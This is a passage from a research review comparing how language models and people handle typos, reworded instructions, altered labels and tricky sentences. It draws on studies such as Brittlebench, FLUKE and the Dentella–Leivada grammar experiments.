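The largest drops were on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. Word-level changes cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%, largely because models copied the damage into their programs. One program could not run because it contained the name "numbe r". A competent programmer would have removed the space, so this is a real failure, but it is weak evidence of whether the model understood the task. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) avoids this problem by adding typos only to the plain-language description of a programming task, not to the code.

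Asking Claude to reason step by step made the drop in accuracy slightly smaller. Across the three most damaging word-level changes, accuracy fell 2.8 points without written reasoning (from 92.0% to 89.2%) and 2.4 points with it (from 93.0% to 90.6%). These scores are higher than those in the table partly because this analysis left out questions where the software could not extract an answer. The changes also lowered the quality of the written reasoning, as rated by GPT-5, and poorer reasoning was associated with wrong answers.

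*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-4o. Step-by-step reasoning raised the model's accuracy on 100 grade-school maths problems from 42% to 90%, but swapping letters in the input lowered it to 70%.

The October revision of *Brittlebench* still includes no frontier models newer than Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, so its results don't measure the best models available at the end of 2026.

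### Which changes do damage

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 small models, with at most 9 billion parameters each. One task was to sort 500 requests to a voice assistant into 60 categories, such as setting an alarm or playing music. The effects below are for the 28 models that scored above 30% on clean text.

| Change to the request | Change in accuracy |
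|---|---|
| All lower case | exactly 0.0 points for every model |
| Punctuation removed | 0.2 points higher on average |
| Neighbouring words swapped | 2.2 points lower on average, 6.4 at worst |
| Typos | from 1.3 to 25.9 points lower |

A result of exactly zero for 28 models is suspicious. The models always chose their most likely answer, so unchanged text would produce unchanged results, and the requests may already have been in lower case. If so, the test did not measure the effect of capital letters. The figure of 25.9 points also needs some caution, because it comes from a reasoning model and the study allowed only 20 tokens per answer. A smaller model of the same kind scored zero on clean text because it used up its tokens before answering. The typo figures come from a single random set of errors.

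Capital letters matter in some tasks. In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to make up to 17 kinds of small changes to items from six tasks, and people checked the changes. The table shows how often the answers of GPT-5, the newest model they tested, changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

| Change | Labelling names | Resolving pronouns | Grade-school maths | Following instructions |
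|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 7.3% | 7.1% | 1.0% | 6.2% |
| Capital letters | 9.1% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| Casual style | 7.4% | 14.0% | 4.0% | 9.0% |
| Singlish dialect | 7.0% | 2.9% | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| Negation | 10.5% | 22.4% | 7.0% | 23.0% |
| Average of all changes | 9.3% | 7.7% | 1.6% | 8.8% |

Each figure for a single change is based on about 100 items, so a difference of a few points between two of them could easily be chance. The averages are more reliable. Capital letters help mark names, so it makes sense that changing them disrupts that task. Changing them also caused problems in instruction-following, where models sometimes treated the capitals in a request as an instruction about how to capitalize.

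Fluent changes often did more harm than corrupted text. Rewriting a sentence in Singlish, the creole English of Singapore ("He dun wan say no"), changed 24.5% of GPT-4o's results on pronouns, while spelling errors changed 5.1%. GPT-5 handled Singlish much better on pronouns, but 11% of its results still changed when instructions were in Singlish. Some models may therefore work less well for people who write correct Singlish than for people who make spelling errors.

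Negation had the largest effect in three of the four tasks in the table, but many of these changes were not meant to preserve meaning. When "They were afraid of the robots" becomes "They were not afraid of the robots", the correct answer may change, and the answer key changes with it. The test then shows whether a model notices a change in meaning. A pharmacy needs that ability, since "not the one for itching" calls for a different drug, but missing the "not" is a different fault from making an error because of a typo. Otmakhova and colleagues interpret the failures on altered maths problems as a sign that models have memorised the familiar version and are answering that instead.

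Reasoning models had no consistent advantage. They were the most stable on maths, and GPT-5 was the most stable on pronouns. But when labelling names, GPT-5 changed its answer on 9.3% of items and DeepSeek R1 on 13.0%, compared with 6.4% to 7.5% for three large models without built-in reasoning. Reasoning models also did worse at spotting contradictions in dialogue. Telling GPT-5 that someone had altered the text, and how, made no consistent difference.

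The same typo can also matter more in some texts than in others. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, heavy typos changed 28% of the 0.8-billion-parameter model's decisions on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which word order and small words often decide the answer. They changed at most 3% of its decisions on descriptions of patients, which contain several clues to the same decision. The pharmacy message about "hydroxalazine" has only one such clue, "itching".

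### Does mastering a task bring robustness?

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that robustness follows from competence at a task, so questions that are truly easy for a model stay easy however they are presented. If they are right, robustness should improve as models get better at each task, and researchers may have less need to study it separately.

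One study tested nine open-weight models on 100 items from each of six datasets. Every item appeared in 24 versions, which combined two phrasings, two numbers of worked examples, three formatting conditions (one without added noise) and two randomness settings. An item counted as robust only if the model gave the same answer all 24 times. When classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and gave the same answer every time on 81% to 94% of items. Consistency was much lower on harder datasets. Across all models and datasets, accuracy accounted for 92.4% of the variation in robustness.

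Part of this relationship follows from arithmetic, because a model that is nearly always right can rarely give conflicting answers. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues therefore compare their results with a random baseline. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each version would get all 24 right about 48% of the time (0.97²⁴), and the real models score well above that. But errors that cluster on the same hard items are enough to raise agreement, as they do with pass^k, so beating the baseline is weaker evidence than it looks.

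A model can also be consistent while getting most answers wrong. In the reanalysis of published results, Llama 3.1 8B scored 4% on a test of financial questions but had the highest robustness of any model, at 63%. Equally accurate models can differ in consistency. Two OpenAI open-weight models both scored 94% on a set of yes-or-no questions, but the larger was consistent on 78% of them and the smaller on 56%.

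*Brittlebench* appears to contradict these findings, but the two studies mostly tested different conditions. The models in *Brittlebench* averaged between 43% and 82% on the original questions, so few had mastered the material. Typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU by only about 2%, less than half its average loss across the six benchmarks, which fits the idea that models are more robust on tasks they do well. The studies also used different kinds of noise. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues replaced spaces with tabs and added random strings, but did not test typos, the change that produced the largest differences between models in the intent study.

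In that study, accuracy was a poor guide to robustness. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean accuracy, at 71.8%, but lost 11.7 points to typos, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 62.4% and lost only 1.3. The comparison shows that the more accurate of two middling models may be less robust, but it doesn't refute the mastery argument, because neither model had mastered the task.

In *FLUKE*, small spelling changes altered GPT-4o's result on 1% of grade-school maths problems. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, heavier letter-swapping lowered the same model's accuracy on the same benchmark by 20 points, from 90%. Being good at a task seems to protect a model from a stray error or an unusual layout, but less reliably from text with errors throughout, which is a reason to keep measuring robustness even on tasks that models do well.

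### Altered meanings and absent people

All of these tests depend on the altered question still having the same answer, and two attempts to check this gave very different figures. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-5 to check 2,400 altered questions, and it classed 99.8% as keeping all the information needed for the original answer. Human experts agreed with it on 94% of a smaller sample. Tran used a different model to compare the meaning of texts before and after a change, and it accepted only 74% of word-level changes. The two checks applied different standards, and a multiple-choice score requires only that the answer stay the same, which it can even when the question's meaning shifts slightly.

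The failures Romanou and colleagues found came from changes to small but crucial words. Splitting "greater than" can damage the logic of a question, and deleting "of" or "to" can make a quantity ambiguous. A sample question in *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) shows how easily a typo can alter such a word. Most of its typos are obvious, such as "zomeone" for "someone", but one turns "when" into "which", a real word that a spelling checker would not flag.

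Some misspellings would leave any reader unsure what the writer meant. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents an Arabic-centred language model, describes 20,000 training examples built around misspellings with more than one plausible correction. The responses in these examples ask for clarification when a wrong guess could change the request, though the developers left the examples out of the final training run. A benchmark that marks a clarifying question as wrong because it doesn't give an answer would penalise a sensible response.

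Five bad questions in 2,400 are too few to explain a fall of several points, so most of the losses in *Brittlebench* are probably failures by the models. But the experts who checked the questions didn't have to answer them, and they saw each original beside its altered version. It is easier to confirm that two versions mean the same thing than to recover the meaning from a page on which half the words contain typos.

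*FLUKE* comes closer to testing people, because online workers labelled the altered texts for four of its tasks without seeing the original labels. But Otmakhova and colleagues used those labels to set the answer key and threw out items that the workers found ambiguous. This left only items that people could solve, which cannot show how often people fail.

None of these studies measured people on both versions of the same questions. Typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 4.3 points. If the same typos had no effect on people's scores, the robustness gap would be 4.3 points, but if they lowered people's scores by 6 points, Claude would be more robust than people.

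## Experiments that reword instructions for people and models alike

The most direct way to measure a robustness gap between models and people is to give both the same task in the same two wordings, one original and one altered. The gap is the models' drop in accuracy minus people's drop.

Subtracting one group's drop in accuracy from the other's removes some effects that could look like a gap in robustness. A rewording may make the task harder for any reader, in which case both drops include that difficulty. People may also be less accurate because they are tired or untrained, but this lowers their scores on both the original and altered wordings, so it largely cancels out.

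Tests of models alone can't show a gap between models and people, however large the effects they find. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found that apparently minor choices, such as the phrasing of a prompt or the choice of model, could shift the labels that models gave to business texts by 12 to 85 percentage points. That is a serious problem for researchers who use the labels as data, but the study, like *Brittlebench*, has no matching figure for people.

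In annotation, a person or model reads a text and picks a label. The task is convenient for a paired experiment because both can follow the same written instructions, word for word. Researchers can reword the instructions without changing the texts. They usually give each wording to a different group of people, so that nobody remembers an earlier answer.

### Ten wordings of the same request

Li and colleagues ran an experiment close to this design, with two tasks. In one, people and models rated how offensive a text was, using five labels from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive". In the other, they chose the emotion they inferred from a text, using 13 labels such as "pride", "fear" and "no-emotion".

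Each task had a plain original set of instructions and nine altered versions. Li and colleagues expected some alterations to make little difference to people, such as misspelling the labels, putting them in capitals or reordering them. They expected others to matter, such as adding definitions, asking for a confidence score or replacing the labels with a numerical scale.

Ten people judged each text under each wording. All lived in the United States, spoke English as their first language and earned £9 an hour. Each person saw only one wording per task, shown above each of 20 texts. Li and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check. Five open-weight models each gave 100 answers for every text and wording, with randomness settings typical of ordinary use.

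For each altered wording, Li and colleagues calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the answers to it and the answers to the original. The average was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for the models. This gap is weak evidence that people are more sensitive to wording, because small samples inflate the measure and the human samples were a tenth the size of the models'. The inflation is roughly similar for every wording, so it raises the human average whether or not the wording matters.

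The human figures varied little from one wording to another, with a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 0.14 for the models. Li and colleagues conclude that people's answers are noisier but depend less on the exact instructions.

That is probably right for these models, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Li and colleagues chose six of the nine altered wordings in each task because they had caused the largest, middling or smallest shifts in the models' answers. This choice builds a wide spread into the models' results, but the same wordings may not affect people as differently. The models' figure also combines five systems, so some of its spread may come from differences between them. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, people may also have stopped reading the instructions once they knew the task. This would make people look more robust than they are.

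Li and colleagues used chi-squared tests to find out which wordings had changed people's answers by more than chance would explain. Eight of the 18 comparisons showed a statistically significant shift.

| Change to the instructions | Offensiveness | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| New label set | shift (both versions) | shift |
| Labels in a different order | shift (reversed) | no clear shift (shuffled) |
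| Misspelled labels | no clear shift | shift |
| Labels in capitals | no clear shift | no clear shift |
| "And" in place of "or" before the last label | no clear shift | no clear shift |
| Added definitions | shift (task and labels) | no clear shift (task only) |
| Request for a confidence score | shift | no clear shift |
| Request for an explanation | not tested on people | no clear shift |
| Request to be careful | no clear shift | shift |

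New label sets gave the strongest evidence of an effect on people and were among the changes that affected the models most. Much of this effect is unavoidable. Five labels don't map neatly onto a seven-point scale, and someone who would label a text "fear" may hesitate over "terror", which replaced it in one version. Because such changes alter the available answers, they don't strictly preserve meaning, and a shift in response to them is weak evidence of poor robustness.

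Misspelled and reordered labels are better tests, because the choices stay the same. Li and colleagues report that typos and reversed labels affected the models more than people, which is the experiment's best evidence of a robustness gap. But reversing the offensiveness labels also shifted people's answers, and so did misspelling the emotion labels. The emotion typos were severe. Only "joy" kept its normal spelling, and "pride" became "pried", a different word. In the offensiveness task, the only error was a missing "e" at the end of "offensive", and it had no clear effect.

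Some of the human shifts may come from differences between raters rather than from the wording. The tests treat every answer as independent, but each person rated 20 texts, and different people saw different wordings. If one group happened to include a few harsh raters, its answers would shift on many texts at once, which could look like an effect of the instructions.

This experiment used models released in 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The largest, Llama 3.3 70B, was the most stable overall, so the results may not apply to today's much more capable models. The tasks were also subjective, so a shift was a change of opinion and not necessarily a mistake. Li and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison on tasks with less inherent uncertainty. Judging whether a sentence is grammatical would be one candidate.

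### Loaded questions and scrambled letters

Survey researchers have known for decades that wording affects people's answers. They have documented several regular patterns:

- People tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, as in "Wouldn't you agree that...?"
- More people will say that something should not be allowed than will say that it should be forbidden.
- In written surveys, people favour options near the top of the list.
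- When a scale loses its middle option, answers move to the mild options on either side.
- When a scale with a middle option gains a "don't know", people without an opinion divide themselves between the two.

In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) looked for these patterns in nine models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Llama 2. They built 2,578 pairs of questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans and collected 50 answers to each question from each model. Some pairs contained one of the changes known to affect people. In others, the second question had typos or scrambled letters, which the researchers expected people to ignore.

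No model showed all five human patterns, and every model's answers shifted significantly under at least some of the spelling changes. GPT-3.5 Turbo tended slightly to agree with leading questions, as people do. But when the same questions had scrambled letters instead of leading wording, its answers shifted about five times as far (28.7 against 5.5 on the study's scale), and in the opposite direction.

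Tjuatja and colleagues also compared the basic versions of Llama 2 with chat versions further trained on human preferences. The chat versions reacted less to changes that bias people, especially changes of wording, but more to spelling errors. The chat version reacted more strongly in 23 of the 29 comparisons where spelling errors affected both versions.

The study tested whether models could stand in for people in surveys, so a model scored badly if it lacked a human bias. But lacking such a bias often makes a model more robust. For example, a model that gives the same answer with and without "Wouldn't you agree" is more robust than a person who follows the hint.

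Tjuatja and colleagues did not put the altered questions to people, so their study can't establish the size of any gap between people and models. They took the expected direction of each human effect from earlier research, which gave no comparable measure of its size. To support the claim that people cope with jumbled letters, they cite work on how readers recognise words, but people who can read a scrambled question may still answer it differently.

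Some of the reworded questions also differ in meaning. In one pair meant to test "allow" against "forbid", the original question is about advertisers who use facial recognition to see how people respond to public displays, while the altered version is about companies that use it to track employees' attendance. A person or a model could sensibly answer these two questions differently.

### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

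Researchers can easily be wrong about how people would react to odd instructions. In 2022, Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick reported that models did about as well with irrelevant or misleading instructions as with proper ones. They assumed people would do much worse with the flawed ones, so they doubted that models understood instructions as people do.

A year later, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*. The underlying task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one example, the first sentence explains that a male rabbit is a buck and a female a doe, and the second calls a female rabbit a buck, so the answer is "no". A misleading instruction asks instead whether the two sentences share many words, which makes the answer "yes". For every misleading instruction, the researchers chose sentences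 that had opposite answers under the two tasks, so each reply showed which task the person or model had done.

The researchers collected 597 responses from online workers and kept 504, excluding people who answered all five questions in less than about 33 seconds. Each person's first question was the test, and the other four checked whether they could do both kinds of task. The researchers gave the same test items to two models with 11 billion parameters, T0++ and Flan-T5, and to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

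The table gives results for two of the 22 instructions. Each figure is the share of answers that were correct for the underlying task, so it should be low when the instruction is to do something else.

| Instruction | People | T0++ | Flan-T5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant remark about word endings | 79% | 83% | 83% | 67% | 75% |
| Misleading question about whether the meanings match | 0% | 100% | 60% | 60% | 100% |

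Irrelevant instructions gave readers nothing to do, and both people and models usually performed the underlying task instead. Across these instructions, people did so more consistently than the models. Still, people behaved in much the same way as models, so the earlier criticism of models was mistaken on this point.

When the instructions were misleading, people followed them, while T0++, Flan-T5 and to a lesser extent GPT-3.5 often went on judging whether the second sentence followed from the first. GPT-4 was closer to people overall, but its results varied a good deal between instructions, and it completely ignored the one in the table. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results aren't evidence about current models.

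The models erred here by changing their answers too little when the request changed. A test that measured robustness by counting changed answers would still have scored them well. A pharmacy customer would have the same problem if they asked whether two prescriptions were for the same drug and were told whether the two were safe to take together.

People also differed from one another. When the researchers added back the hurried workers, the results for every kind of instruction moved towards 50%, the score expected from guessing. In a pilot with 29 people who had never taken part in language research, participants seemed to follow misleading instructions more literally than a less restricted group had.

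In another pilot, students received feedback that fitted the underlying task even when their instructions did not. One student who was told to judge paraphrases soon worked out what the researchers wanted, but another who was asked about grammar never settled on one interpretation.

### Texts that divide people too

Rewording an instruction may change an answer because the reader is oversensitive to wording, or because the text is so borderline that a slight change of emphasis can change how it is classified. If borderline cases are responsible, a model's answers should change most on texts that people also find hard to classify.

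Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested this with 14 classification tasks from political science, such as deciding whether a United Nations speech presented climate change as a security threat. The three researchers, all doctoral students, independently labelled 100 texts for each task. Seven open-weight models labelled the same texts under 64 versions of the instructions, which included or left out components such as a definition, classification rules or an assigned role.

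Suppose a share p of the 64 versions leads a model to answer "yes" to a text. The study measures disagreement as

2p(1 − p)

This is the probability that two versions picked at random (possibly the same one twice) give different answers. It is zero when all versions agree and 50% when they split evenly. The table shows the average for the seven tasks on which the people agreed most.

| Model | Texts on which all three people agreed | Texts on which they disagreed |
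|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.7% | 13.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.3% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.8% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.4% | 18.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.6% | 17.3% |

Changing the instructions affected six of the seven models about two to four times as much on texts that people disagreed about as on texts they agreed about. The same six models showed this pattern on the other seven tasks. Mistral 7B, the oldest model, was about equally unstable on both kinds of text, which suggests a more general weakness.

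Random variation explains some of the disagreement across the 64 versions for some models. Nakamura and colleagues also ran each model ten times with identical instructions. GPT-OSS 20B changed its label at least once on 11% of the texts that people agreed about and on 41% of those they disagreed about. Gemma 3 27B did so on only 1% and 2%, so most of its disagreement across the versions probably comes from the changes in instructions.

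Ambiguity therefore accounts for part of these models' prompt sensitivity, but not all of it. On texts that all three people had labelled identically, the six more stable models still gave different labels under two versions of the instructions 4% to 8% of the time. Some of this remaining sensitivity may be reasonable, because a version without the classification rules gives less guidance. The people worked only from the full instructions, so the comparison can't show how much their labels would have changed across the 64 versions.

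### Paired tests with newer models

Nakamura and colleagues gave people and newer models the same two sets of instructions for one task, which was to decide whether passages in documents from Cold War crises were mainly about an opponent's politics or about military matters. After the first round of labelling, the researchers wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. The three researchers and 13 models then labelled the same texts again. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026) and GPT-5.5 (released in April 2026).

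The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. With the longer instructions, agreement among the people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed with people more, and several reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small older models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse.

People and capable models thus responded similarly to clearer instructions. However, the researchers intended the clearer instructions to change the answers, so the experiment does not test robustness to rewording that preserves meaning. The people had also written the new rules and seen the texts before, which may have helped them agree.

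*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares people and models on everyday reasoning problems, varying either a single word or the way the prompt frames the problem. Both groups sometimes answered a problem differently when its framing changed, and they often got the same problems right and wrong. In 15 of 22 combinations of problem type and prompt format, answers from Gemma 4 12B, a small open-weight model, correlated with individual participants' answers as closely as participants' answers correlated with one another's. This is evidence that the model and people show similar patterns of error, but one could still be more sensitive to wording than the other. A one-word difference can also change the correct answer, so not all of these comparisons test robustness.

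A brief search found no experiment that tested people and the frontier models of 2026 on the same meaning-preserving changes to instructions. The direct evidence that models are more sensitive than people to typos and label order therefore comes from the five older models that Li and colleagues tested.

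## Experiments on understanding sentences

How offensive a text is depends partly on who reads it. People disagree less about grammar, since nearly every English speaker accepts "I ate an apple" and rejects "Apple ate I an". Questions about who did what to whom also have fairly definite answers, so mistakes by a person or a model are easier to identify.

The linguists Vittoria Dentella, Evelina Leivada and their colleagues ran the best-known experiments of this kind and concluded that language models performed much worse than people. Other researchers reanalysed or reran the experiments and largely disagreed.

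### Judging grammar

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, tested two versions of GPT-3 and an early ChatGPT on 80 English sentences, five correct and five incorrect for each of eight points of grammar. One incorrect sentence begins "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired" but has no verb for "the athlete". They asked each model ten times whether each sentence was grammatically correct. They also asked 80 native speakers, each of whom judged the ten sentences for one point of grammar ten times each. The study could therefore measure how consistently each person answered, which most human baselines cannot.

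The models answered 56% to 59% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They answered "yes" to about three-quarters of the questions, so they did fairly well on correct sentences but no better than chance on incorrect ones. People were well above chance on both. The difference between people and models came almost entirely from the incorrect sentences.

The models also changed their answer to a sentence about one time in five from one showing to the next. People were more consistent on the incorrect sentences, and they became more accurate and more consistent as the sentences were repeated, while the models did not. This result concerns consistency, not robustness, and it is confounded by the bias towards "yes", since a system that always said "yes" would never change its answer.

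GPT-4 did much better. *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2024) tested it on four of the eight points of grammar, and it scored 80%, compared with 76% for people. It judged 93.5% of the grammatical sentences correctly, which implies that it judged about two-thirds of the ungrammatical ones correctly, so some of the bias remained. It also changed its answer slightly more often than people did (12.5% against 9.6%). The sentences were already online by then, so they may have been in GPT-4's training data.

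### Asking for a judgement and measuring a probability

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, object that the question tests two things at once. To answer it, a model needs a sense of grammar and also has to know what "grammatically correct" means. They left out the question and compared the probabilities that a model assigns to two nearly identical sentences, such as these:

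- The key to the drawers is on the table.
- The key to the drawers are on the table.

A model's probability for a sentence is the product of its probabilities for each token, given the tokens before it. Both sentences start with the same five words, so the comparison depends on what follows. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 20% as the next word and "are" 2%, and "on the table" is equally likely after either. The first sentence is then ten times as probable as the second, so the model passes the test.

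If someone asks the same model whether the second sentence is grammatically correct, its answer depends on the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" after the question. These probabilities reflect how the model has learned to use the phrase "grammatically correct" and how it usually replies to such questions. It could answer "Yes" for both sentences while giving "is" a much higher probability than "are" in its own writing.

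Hu and colleagues wrote a partner for each of the 80 original sentences. The two GPT-3 models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in all or nearly all pairs for seven of the eight points of grammar. The exception was centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another, as in the sentence about the trophy. People had also done badly on these sentences, getting 47% correct. Across the whole set, fewer people had accepted the sentences that were less probable relative to their partners, with correlations of about 0.7 in strength.

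The original experiment also gave people and models slightly different tasks. People pressed one of two keys, while models could give any reply. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the exact instructions that people had received, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in all but the older GPT-3 model. Both versions of GPT-3 stayed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people. Some of the official answers are also doubtful. For example, "Gary still perhaps drives to work" counts as ungrammatical, but 43% of the participants accepted it.

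Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) argue in *Reply to Hu et al* that Hu and colleagues held people and models to different standards, because people judged sentences one at a time while the models only had to rank two. Leivada and colleagues looked for the probability cut-off that best separated correct sentences from incorrect ones. It classified 60% of sentences correctly for one GPT-3 model and 58% for the other, hardly better than the models' own yes-or-no answers.

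They are right that ranking a pair is an easier task. But a single probability cut-off is a poor test of grammatical knowledge, because extra words and rare words also lower a sentence's probability. A long, correct sentence about an ancient manuscript and a card catalogue will be less probable than the ungrammatical "The key to the drawers are on the table", however much grammar the model has learned.

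Linguists have ways to correct for this. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, describes one called SLOR:

SLOR = (log P(S) − log Pᵤ(S)) / |S|

P(S) is the model's probability for the sentence, Pᵤ(S) is the probability the sentence would have if its words occurred independently at their usual frequencies, and |S| is the sentence's length. The score is high when the words are more probable together than they would be if they occurred independently.

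Lappin also reports a 2026 experiment by Jang and colleagues in which adjusted probabilities from several small open models correlated at 0.72 to 0.79 with people's ratings of single sentences. When prompted directly for a rating, one of those models reached 0.88 and GPT-4o reached 0.89. These results weaken both sides' arguments, because models can match people's judgements of single sentences quite closely, and prompting them directly no longer seems to understate their ability.

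To test robustness in the same experiment, Jang and colleagues sometimes showed an image before the sentence, though the image had no bearing on whether the sentence was well formed. The image barely changed people's ratings, but it moved the models' ratings towards the middle of the scale. People's ratings shift in a similar way when they first read an unrelated passage of text. Jang and colleagues suggest that people can easily ignore an image when judging a sentence, while a model processes the two together.

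### Who deceived whom

In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2024), Dentella, Günther, Leivada and two colleagues then tried a task that avoids grammatical terms. They wrote 40 short texts, each with a question. For example, one text was "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question was whether Mary deceived Lucy (she did). They tested seven models, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Gemini, mostly in December 2023. Each model answered each question three times with no length limit and three times in one word. Four hundred people answered 20 questions each, also three times.

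As a group, the models performed at chance. GPT-4 was the most accurate at 83%, followed by Llama 2 and Falcon at 66%, while people averaged about 90%. Bard gave the same answer all three times on 66% of the questions, the lowest share of any model, and Falcon did so on 83%, the highest. People were more consistent than the models as a group, and 51 people made no mistakes. The researchers concluded that the models lacked a real understanding of language.

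Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, suspected that people had done well by looking back at the text after reading the question. They gave the same items to 120 new participants. Those who saw the text and question together scored 85%, while those who could not return to the text scored 73%. GPT-4 scored 81% when it gave one-word answers. A newer OpenAI reasoning model, which the paper calls o1 in some places and o1-mini in others, answered every question correctly.

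Letting people reread seems the fairer comparison for written tasks, because a pharmacist can reread a message as often as necessary and a model has the whole text available when it answers. Goldberg and colleagues consider reading without looking back the more natural test, which may be true for speech. When people could reread, they still did better than GPT-4, though only slightly in the new experiment, and worse than the reasoning model.

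Goldberg and colleagues also question the answer key. One question is whether Molly was kissed, given the sentence "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly". The official answer is "no", but a kiss is often mutual. Actions that are often mutual appeared in 40% of the questions, and both people and some of the weaker models made more mistakes on those questions. When Goldberg and colleagues rechecked the models' longer answers, they decided that the original study had marked a quarter of them wrongly or too harshly.

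Leivada's group has since repeated the experiment in 12 languages, with three newer models and 40 native speakers of each language (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*). The table shows estimated accuracy in five of the languages.

| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
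| English | 94% | 82% | 91% | 75% |
| Spanish | 95% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Italian | 94% | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| Greek | 94% | 72% | 66% | 63% |
| Japanese | 98% | 59% | 59% | 51% |

People were significantly more accurate in all but two of the 36 comparisons (GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian). But the original finding about consistency largely reversed. Grok-3 was more consistent than people in nine languages and DeepSeek-V3 in seven, while GPT-4o was less consistent in most. In Japanese, Grok-3 often repeated the same wrong answer.

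Translating a question preserves its meaning, so the large differences between languages suggest that these models are not robust to a change of language. These differences do not show a robustness gap in the usual sense, because each person answered only in their native language, and most people would do far worse in the other eleven languages.

Moskvina and colleagues asked for one-word answers, so the models could not write out their reasoning, and none of the three was a dedicated reasoning model. This may explain why they made errors on the English questions that OpenAI's reasoning model had answered perfectly the year before. Nobody seems to have tested a reasoning model on the questions in the other 11 languages, so it is unclear whether such a model would also be weak in Greek and Japanese.

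### Nested sentences

An earlier dispute was about how researchers had prepared people and models for a test. It began with sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car". The verb "holds" has to agree with "man", although the sentence begins with "The keys" and "near the cabinet" separates "man" from the verb. As Lappin recounts, Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa were almost perfect when that phrase was absent. When it was present, they scored below chance, meaning they usually chose the wrong form of the verb, while people generally did better.

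Andrew Lampinen pointed out in 2024 that people in such experiments received instructions and so knew the task was about grammar, while the models received only the sentences and were just continuing text. Lampinen tested two versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 model from DeepMind, with two or eight completed example sentences before each test sentence.

With two examples, the smaller version did at least as well as people, and better on some of the more complex sentences. The larger one outperformed people on almost every type of sentence. Both improved with eight examples. Two sentences are not much to learn from, and Lampinen notes that they contained less information than the instructions given to people. This suggests that the examples revealed an ability the models already had instead of teaching them something new. Chinchilla was also much larger than GPT-2, so the examples may not explain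 all of the improvement.

Lappin cites a proposal by Oh and Linzen that may explain why models now do so well on such sentences. A person has to keep each unfinished clause in mind until its verb appears, and this gets harder with each added clause. A model can instead use attention to draw on any earlier word directly.

### Sentences that mislead people

Some sentences mislead even fluent readers. "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine at first, but it makes no sense because "more people" has to be compared with another number of people, and "than I have" doesn't give one. Linguists call such a sentence a comparative illusion.

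*Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) treats the illusion as a product of sensible guesswork. On this kind of account, a reader considers what the writer probably meant and how easily that meaning could have produced the words on the page:

P(meaning | words) ∝ P(meaning) × P(words | meaning)

People often accept the sentence "More people have been to Russia than I have", although its comparison makes no sense. A writer is unlikely to mean something nonsensical, so readers settle on a similar meaning that makes sense, perhaps that other people have been to Russia too. A pharmacist does the same when reading "refil" as "refill". Falling for an illusion can therefore be a side effect of robust reading, and a model that never fell for one might also be worse at repairing mistakes.

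Goldberg and colleagues asked participants to rate the sentence about Russia from 1 (ungrammatical) to 7 (grammatical), and the average rating was 4.85. GPT-4o gave a 5 to a similar sentence about dogs visiting a park. When the researchers told it to answer as a professional linguist would, its rating rose to 6, although linguists reject such sentences. People also disagreed with linguists about other sentences. "Dogs dogs dog dogs" is grammatical, because "dog" can be a verb meaning to follow, but people gave it an average rating of only 2.08.

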